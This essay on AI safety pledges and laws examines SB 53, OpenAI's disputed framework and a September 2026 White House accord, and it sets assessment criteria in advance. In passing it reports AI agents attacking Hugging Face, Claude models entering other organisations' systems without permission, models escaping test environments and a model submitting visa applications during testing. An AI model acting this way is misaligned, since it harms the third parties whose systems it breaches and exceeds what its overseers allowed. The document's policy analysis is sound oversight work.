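Even an attorney general with subpoena powers has trouble finding out what a developer is doing. California complains that OpenAI mostly sent it public information, blog posts and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). But if the case reaches trial, it could produce evidence of hidden conduct that assessors usually lack.

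Other suits against OpenAI concern safety promises less directly. Florida sued in June 2026 under its deceptive practices law, and the Florida Department of Legal Affairs wants to hold chief executive Sam Altman personally liable. In August, state attorneys general warned the company in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that it might have violated consumer protection law. Eight states sued in October, mostly over harm to ChatGPT's users. They also allege that OpenAI misled people into thinking it had tested the product adequately, according to Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*. They want orders against misleading safety claims, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*

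In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a private plaintiff in Hawaii explains that he wants a court to halt OpenAI's products in the state until the company takes several steps, including restoring its dropped pledge to devote 20% of its resources to alignment and safety research. His case looks difficult because a member of the public usually has no contract that lets him enforce a company's general promises.

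### Laws that turn pledges into duties

Several laws now require things that developers had previously only promised:

| Law | Key date | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 | Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it |
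| New York's RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Large developers must publish and follow a framework, and report safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Annual audits |

SB 53 mostly leaves the content of the framework to the developer. The developer must explain how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, but it chooses its own thresholds and may change the framework if it publishes its reasons within 30 days. The law also forbids misleading statements about compliance. Only California's attorney general can enforce these rules, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

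SB 53 also requires a developer to publish a transparency report no later than the day it releases a new frontier model. A large developer must summarise its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. Google's delays in publishing its Gemini 2.5 Pro report and naming its testers would be much harder to defend under SB 53 than under the Seoul commitments.

New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Illinois audits could help an assessor more than either state's publication rule if the auditors see more than documents.

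The European Commission can now demand information, evaluate a model, order a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It must find a violation of the AI Act to impose a fine, so breaching the Code of Practice isn't enough by itself. But the Act requires the Commission to consider a firm's commitments under the Code when setting a fine, so signing has some legal effect.

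### GPT-5.3-Codex and the first test of SB 53

In February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating the law by breaking its own safety framework. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. The framework called for safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

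OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only when a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. It also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the model's safety report (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

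OpenAI may always have intended this interpretation, and earlier internal documents could prove it. But it published the clarification when it released the model, so outsiders could not object beforehand. The defence also depends on OpenAI's measurement of long-range autonomy, which it admits is uncertain because it has no definitive test and relies on proxies and expert judgement. The Midas Project points out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

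The attorney general's office refused to confirm or deny that it was investigating, and no penalty appears to have followed. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment, this time for models it used internally. California's November lawsuit could have settled the meaning of the framework, but neither of its two claims is brought under SB 53 itself. (The Unfair Competition Law does cover unlawful business practices, so the state could still rely on breaches of other laws.)

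Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. A developer can adopt almost any plan as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it. Developers therefore have a reason to write vaguer frameworks, since breaking a promise could now cost them $1 million. An assessor should compare frameworks from before and after January 2026 to see whether developers weakened their wording as the legal risk grew.

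### What a law does to the measurement

Once a law requires what a firm had pledged to do, the firm's compliance no longer shows that the pledge had an effect. Suppose Firm A's pledge contains ten duties. It meets seven, and would have met five without signing, so the compliance effect is 20 percentage points. A new law then requires the two duties that Firm A met only because it had signed. Firm A still meets seven, but it would now do so without having signed, so the effect of signing has fallen to zero even though the firm's conduct is the same.

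Companies prepare for new laws in advance, so evidence about published frameworks needs a cut-off earlier than 1 January 2026, when California's SB 53 took effect. The state enacted the law in September 2025, and by November lawyers were telling clients to plan for it. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) also noted that the attorney general planned to hire an AI expert and technologists to help with enforcement.

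Later evidence can still be useful when the law doesn't apply. SB 53 requires a framework only from companies with annual revenue of about $500 million or more, so the law isn't the obvious explanation when a smaller signatory publishes its first framework in 2026. The company might still be preparing for growth or satisfying a customer rather than acting on its pledge.

A pledge may also continue to affect a firm's conduct through the law. Suppose a firm wrote a strict threshold into its framework in 2025 because of the Seoul commitments. SB 53 now gives the firm a legal reason to respect that threshold until it revises the framework. Even if the firm complies because of the law, the pledge may be why the threshold is strict.

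### When the government that asked for the pledge leaves

Donald Trump's election in November 2024 created a natural test of the White House commitments, because the administration that had requested them was about to leave. For FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*, reporters asked all 16 signatories whether they would stick to them:

| Response | Companies |
|---|---|
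| Stood by the commitments | Inflection, Nvidia, Scale AI |
| Gave a general statement | Amazon, IBM, OpenAI, Salesforce |
| Declined to comment | Anthropic, Microsoft |
| No answer reported | Adobe, Apple, Cohere, Google, Meta, Palantir, Stability AI |

Only three companies clearly said yes. OpenAI said it would work with the new administration as it had with the old one, and pointed to posts in which Altman congratulated Trump. IBM used its answer to oppose mandatory third-party audits.

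These answers don't reliably show what the companies were doing. When Wang and colleagues scored the evidence available at the end of 2024, Inflection had met 37% of the indicators, while Anthropic and Microsoft, which declined to comment, had met 80% and 73%. A company that doesn't want to annoy a new president has a good reason to avoid praising his predecessor's programme, whether or not it is keeping its commitments.

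The experts FedScoop consulted disagreed about what would happen next. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution expected compliance and safety to become lower priorities. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals thought companies would probably keep investing in many of the areas the commitments covered. If he was right, much of that work did not depend on the pledge.

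In March 2025, after the change of government, TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had removed its description of the commitments from its website. The company said it remained committed to them. No one appears to have repeated the 30-indicator scoring since then. A new round would help show whether companies had been behaving better because of political pressure, although California and the EU adopted new rules during 2025 that could have offset any decline.

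### Clauses that depend on rivals

Some developers' frameworks make their commitments depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, the company's adoption of the protocols depends partly on whether others adopt similar ones. Since its 2026 rewrite, Anthropic's framework no longer commits the company to pausing when it doesn't have a significant lead.

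There is a reasonable argument for these clauses. If a rival has already released an equally dangerous model, a firm that holds its own back loses customers and may prevent little harm. A firm might also accept stricter duties if it knows it won't have to bear them alone. And a rival thinking of cutting corners on safety has to consider that everyone else could then do the same.

However, a firm using the clause decides for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, and it profits from deciding that they aren't. The clause also becomes easier to use as the industry grows. Suppose each rival has an independent 10% chance per year of releasing a model that looks poorly protected. With five rivals, the chance that none does so in a given year is 0.9⁵, or 59%. With 11 rivals it falls to 31%, so in most years a firm could find an excuse to use the clause. The releases may not be independent,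 since one firm's use of its clause can give the next firm a reason to use its own.

Assessors need to include the clause in the indicator. For OpenAI, a suitable test would be whether the company had the required safeguards or had publicly announced an adjustment under the clause. It would fail if it relaxed its safeguards without an announcement. If it announced the adjustment and met the other conditions, it would pass with weaker safeguards, so the assessor should report the safeguards separately.

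### Do firms endorse pledges to avert regulation?

A law that binds every developer removes much of the reason for such clauses, so a firm worried about rivals might welcome such a law. Critics of voluntary frameworks, however, suspect that firms endorse pledges to keep governments from passing laws.

The critics' most direct evidence comes from California. In August 2025, while the state was considering SB 53, OpenAI (2025) asked it to accept a developer's signature on a framework like the EU Code, or on a safety agreement with a federal agency, as compliance with state requirements. OpenAI also lobbied against SB 53 that year.

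The letter is weaker evidence than it seems. The EU Code is connected to a binding law, so a developer that relied on it would still have had legal duties, and a company can reasonably object to having to satisfy several overlapping regimes. The request about federal agreements fits the critics' account better, because developers can choose whether to enter into them. In any case, California passed the law, SB 53, which lets developers use equivalent federal rules for reporting incidents but doesn't excuse signatories from publishing and following a framework.

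A year later, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach a third party's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. A company that only wanted to avoid regulation would be unlikely to ask for this. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 in 2025, before it passed.

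But OpenAI made its request a month after disclosing that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and the rule would cover that kind of failure. By then OpenAI had to improve its monitoring anyway, so the rule would have added relatively little work. An expert told Fortune (2026) that the proposal might protect OpenAI's lead by creating an obstacle for competitors, and could help it show regulators and investors that it supported safety. A firm with these motives would act much like one that sincerely wanted its rivals to be safer.

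Developers more plausibly endorse pledges to influence which rules they get than to avert all regulation, and the second explanation is wrong for at least OpenAI and Anthropic. An assessor could test the first by comparing a firm's public endorsements with its submissions on particular bills, and checking whether it supports duties that would burden the firm itself, such as outside audits with published results.

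Even a sincere pledge could reduce safety if it made legislators less likely to pass a law. Suppose a pledge raises compliance with good safety practices by five percentage points, and a law would raise it by 30. If the pledge reduces the chance of the law from 50% to 30%, the expected loss is 0.2 × 30, or six points, which exceeds the five points gained. With these numbers, the pledge does net harm whenever it lowers the chance of the law by more than about 17 percentage points.

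Nobody has measured how much pledges affect the chance of legislation. They did not stop California from passing SB 53, even though the AI industry is important to the state's budget. California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). It is harder to attribute the lack of a comparable federal law to pledges, since President Trump opposed slowing AI development anyway.

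## A worked assessment of the White House accord of September 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is a useful test case because its first deadline was still almost four weeks away as of 4 December 2026. An assessor can therefore decide what would count as an effect before knowing what the companies did, which removes the temptation to pick whichever test gives the more interesting answer.

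### The text and its authors

Trump posted the accord on his social network, Truth Social, and the White House posted it on X. It has one page of text and one page of signatures. The Associated Press lists the signatories as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

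Each company promises four "layers of controls and audits", in the wording that The Western Journal quotes:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
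2. An internal team with the power to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the controls, receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also promise to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

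Zuckerberg seems to have written the first draft. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traces the idea to a state dinner for Chinese President Xi Jinping the week before the signing. Zuckerberg sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson, and they discussed concerns about AI regulation. According to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026), Zuckerberg then talked to Huang about principles that the main AI companies could accept, and sent a draft to other executives before they met Trump. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, adds that Politico's sources called Zuckerberg the chief architect, and that two of them said Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text.

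The accord therefore counts as a co-drafted framework for Meta and probably for Nvidia. It is harder to classify for the other four companies, because nobody has reported whether any of them changed or blocked a sentence.

An outside audit was an odd choice if Zuckerberg wanted a text that required no change from Meta, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised more outside scrutiny than Meta had. But he let each company choose its own auditor, and the accord sets no penalties. Meta may have found these terms easier to accept than the external evaluations in the EU Code of Practice, which it refused to sign.

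The accord went from idea to signature in about a week, so the companies had little time to change their practices in anticipation. A score based on their conduct in mid-September should be a clean baseline.

### The December milestones

The accord had no timetable. On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories and set dates. CNA (2026), which carries a Reuters report on the White House statement, and Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from a Russian state outlet, quote the main passages:

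| Deadline | Milestone | Strength of the promise |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team | The companies agreed to do it |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The companies agreed to do it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | The companies "agreed to announce" it |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for controls | The companies "committed to" it |
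| 31 January 2027 | Hold a board committee meeting to review compliance with the accord | The companies "will aim to" do it |

A company without minimum standards on 1 February will have broken a commitment. If a company's board committee first meets in March, an assessor should record only a missed aim, and the company can say it tried. It is strange that the accord uses its weakest verb for the meeting, since calling one is much easier than writing standards for controlling an advanced model. The companies may have had a good reason, because executives can't easily make promises on behalf of an independent committee, particularly one that doesn't exist yet.

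All of these verbs come from the White House. The companies signed the accord in September, but the December statement is the government's account of what they agreed to. An assessor should ask each company to confirm the dates. If a company won't, the assessor should treat its endorsement of the deadline as weaker.

The milestones also require less than the accord does. A company could meet all five with a new team, a contract, a timetable, a standards document and a meeting, without putting any new controls in place. The roadmap has a deadline, but there is no date for implementing its controls or for the first audit. The auditor is due a month before the standards it would presumably use. That order makes sense if the auditor helps to write the standards, but the auditor would then be checking its own work.

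### What the signatories had already done or promised

The Associated Press reported that some of the accord's measures were ones the companies were "already taking in some form" or had promised before. An assessor has to identify those measures for each company. In the table below, "Not established" means that public evidence does not settle the question.

| Duty | Indicator | Sufficient evidence | Position before 29 September | Additional duty? |
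|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor models for dangerous capabilities and misalignment | Has written minimum standards for monitoring by 31 January | Dated standards, and results for a model tested under them | All six had published frontier safety frameworks | Mostly no, though the minimum standards may be new |
| Keep models out of other systems | Has published a dated roadmap by 31 December | A roadmap listing controls that the company lacked in September | Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed failures. Google, Nvidia and xAI: not established | The roadmap probably is |
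| Internal checking team | Has a team separate from the staff who run the controls | A named head, a budget and a documented power to require fixes | All six had promised in Seoul to assign roles and resources. A separate team: not established at any | Unclear |
| External auditor | Has hired an independent auditor by 31 December | The auditor's name, start date and scope | Anthropic: promised compliance reviews and embedded evaluators. OpenAI: promised security audits and embedded evaluators. Google and xAI: promised external evaluations under the EU Code. Meta and Nvidia: promised external red-teaming in 2023 | Yes for Meta and Nvidia, partly for Google and xAI, little for Anthropic and OpenAI |
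| Board committee | An independent committee has met by 31 January | A charter, a list of members and the date of the meeting | OpenAI: had a safety committee. Meta: had a privacy committee. Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and xAI: not established | Little for OpenAI, probably for Meta, unclear for the rest |
| Meetings on standards | The signatories have met and produced a standard | A published text with the names of the companies that adopted it | Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI: already met through the Frontier Model Forum. Nvidia: not a member at the end of 2024. xAI: not established | Perhaps for Nvidia and xAI |

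The accord's duties may not apply equally to all six signatories. They cover companies "training and deploying frontier models", but the accord doesn't define a frontier model. Nvidia trains models but mostly sells chips. If none of its models counts as frontier, an assessor should mark its monitoring duties "not applicable" instead of "passed".

The duty to prevent unintended access responds to incidents disclosed before the signing. Anthropic had reported four cases of its Claude models getting into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, cited these incidents to the Associated Press as a reason not to put "so much faith in self-policing". He expects the consequences of such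 failures to grow as models improve. Zuckerberg argued in a post after the signing that the promised controls and reviews should give people more confidence in the labs' technology.

A list of specific new controls is better evidence for settling this disagreement than the number of incidents a company reports, because better monitoring will probably detect more incidents. The table therefore uses the roadmap.

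An assessor also has to exclude changes that came before the accord. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over its own safety concerns on 28 September, the day before Brockman signed. That may have been a good decision, but an assessor can't credit it to the accord.

The important word in the accord's commitment on internal teams is "empower". On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had disregarded staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. According to Duball's summary of the report in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, company emails showed executives calling for faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks. If the report is accurate, OpenAI already had staff who could spot the problem but lacked the power to stop the tests.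 The December milestone requires companies only to "form" a team, so they could meet it without giving the team that power. A strict assessor would want an example of the team forcing a change that a product manager opposed.

The duty to name an external auditor is the most informative because the signatories started from such different positions. On 12 September, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to having third-party evaluators work inside the company. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. If either company names those evaluators as its auditor in December, it will comply with the accord by doing what it had already promised 17 days before signing.

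Google and xAI are intermediate cases. The EU Code's external evaluations test a model, whereas the accord's auditor examines the company's controls. An outside laboratory could show that a model is bad at designing pathogens without learning whether the company would notice if the model broke into another firm's server.

State law adds little to the 2026 baseline because Illinois' annual audits don't begin until 2028, though a company might hire an auditor early to prepare. Federal requests matter more. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that in June Trump signed an executive order asking developers for a month's access to advanced models before release. According to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), at least five of the six signatories also attended the August meeting on the White House's unpublished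 framework. Those companies may therefore already have agreed to some kind of outside checking.

Trump seemed doubtful about outside inspection. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models", he told reporters after the signing. He has a point, since few organisations can audit a frontier developer competently. Business Standard describes the outside check as a response to the worry that developers mostly assess their own safety. A lenient indicator would require only a named auditor, while a strict one would require the auditor to have tested the controls itself. No company is likely to meet the strict indicator by 31 December.

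OpenAI has the clearest head start on the board committee. In September 2024 it announced that its Safety and Security Committee would become an independent board committee with the authority to delay a release. That was almost two years before its agents attacked Hugging Face, so having a committee is weak evidence of safe conduct. Meta's board has had an independent privacy committee since its settlement with the FTC, but overseeing privacy is different from overseeing the controls on a frontier model. For xAI and Google, an assessor also has to decide which company's board counts, because xAI belongs to SpaceX and Google to Alphabet.

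Basu reports that David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The board oversight duty best supports his claim, because it makes named directors responsible for getting problems fixed. Alex Pascal, the executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, thinks responsibility has to come from outside the companies. He called for "robust legal liability", regulation and an end to the race that leads developers to make unsafe decisions. The accord imposes no penalty on a director who ignores an auditor's warning, although shareholders or a regulator might still act under other laws.

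The promise to meet on standards could ease the race that Pascal describes if it makes each company more confident that its rivals will take precautions too. Huang said that developers were "moving together as one". Zuckerberg called the accord a start that "the whole industry could come to". Amodei also called it only a start and said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". An assessor can test Huang's claim by checking whether the companies adopt the same minimum standards in January or six different ones.

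### Microsoft and Amazon as a comparison group

Microsoft and Amazon are the best available comparison for the signatories. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, attended the White House lunch, but neither company signed. Both train their own models, endorsed the 2023 White House commitments and the Seoul commitments, and published frontier safety frameworks. Executives from AMD and Palantir also attended but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. They are less useful comparisons because AMD makes chips and Palantir mostly builds software on other companies' models. Chinese and European developers would be worse comparisons because they face different governments and most started with weaker safety practices.

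Microsoft and Amazon are still far from ideal comparisons. Nobody has explained why they didn't sign. Bezos no longer runs Amazon, so the missing signature could reflect who attended the lunch rather than the company's view of the accord. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon in Anthropic, so new practices could spread from a signatory to its investor. Either company could also sign later, so the assessor should record their practices now.

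Two non-signatories are also too few for comparing average scores. If scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, as in the earlier example with 13 firms, the gap between the six signatories and two non-signatories would have to exceed about 30 points to be distinguishable from chance. Difference-in-differences wouldn't solve this problem.

Looking at a single duty works slightly better. Suppose that six of the eight companies have named an external auditor by 1 January. If signing made no difference, the chance that those six would be the six signatories is 1 in 28, or about 4%. If only five have named one and all five are signatories, the chance is 6 in 56, or 11%. But Anthropic and OpenAI had promised outside evaluators before the accord existed. Excluding them leaves four signatories and two non-signatories, and even a perfect split between those groups would occur by chance one time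 in 15. The comparison can support other evidence but can't establish an effect on its own.

### Other reasons for a change this winter

The signatories face several other pressures to do what the accord requires. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until about 12 February, to work out how the government should handle rapid AI development (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It commissioned a report on three kinds of risk: cybersecurity, biosecurity, and model control and accountability. These risks overlap heavily with those the accord covers, and a company might improve its controls to influence the report or to avoid looking bad in it.

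A State Department spokesman quoted in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) said the task force had by then taken its first "action", after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing. If Anthropic tightens its controls this winter, the incident and the government's reaction would be at least as plausible a cause as its signing of the accord.

The courts and the FTC are also pressing OpenAI, and to a lesser extent Anthropic, over the same failures. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January, between the accord's two deadlines, so a safety document published in the first week of January could easily be a response to that law. Anthropic is preparing to go public, which gives it a reason to strengthen board oversight even if it had not signed the accord.

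The meeting of 3 December also complicates the assessment. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's judgment that it "adds heft to the agreement". The White House says it invited only signatories, so the pressure from the meeting may itself be an effect of signing. But a company that did nothing for two months and then hired an auditor in three weeks was probably responding to the deadline, not to the text it had signed. An assessor can separate the two by recording when each company began looking for an auditor. A search that began in October or November is better evidence that the accord as Zuckerberg drafted it had an effect.

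### Criteria fixed in advance

The assessor should save each company's framework, board charters and list of outside evaluators before 31 December, then check the indicators on 1 January and 1 February. The following readings apply whatever the companies turn out to have done:

| Result | Reading |
|---|---|
| Meta or Nvidia hires an independent auditor of its controls, Microsoft and Amazon do not, and a dated internal document gives the accord as the reason | Effect |
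| Several signatories adopt board charters requiring the external auditor to report to the committee, and Microsoft and Amazon do not | Probably an effect, because the accord's wording is distinctive |
| Anthropic or OpenAI names the evaluators it promised on 12 September | Compliance only |
| OpenAI's existing committee meets in January to review the accord | Compliance only |
| A signatory publishes a roadmap that repeats its existing framework | Compliance only, on the lenient test |
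| Signatories hire auditors, and so do Microsoft and Amazon | Compliance only, unless there is evidence that the non-signatories copied them |
| A company announces that it has hired an auditor but gives no name or scope | Neither, because outsiders can't verify it |
| A company publishes no roadmap by 31 December | Neither, and a missed milestone |
| A company says nothing about its internal team | Neither, and not proof of a breach |

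Silence counts differently in the last two rows because the companies agreed to announce the roadmap but didn't agree to announce the team.

The first result requires a document that outsiders may never see. This requirement is deliberately strict because so many other pressures could lead a company to hire an auditor this winter. The lawsuits against OpenAI could produce minutes, contracts or testimony, but such evidence would be most valuable for Meta and Nvidia. Either company could provide it voluntarily by publishing its auditor's terms of engagement and the date it decided to hire one.

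Anthropic and OpenAI need a further check because the accord could lead them to do less. Both promised to have evaluators work inside the company, but a yearly visit from an auditor would satisfy the accord. If either company hires such an auditor and then drops the embedded evaluators, citing the accord as the new industry standard, it will have met the milestone, but the accord will have had a negative effect.
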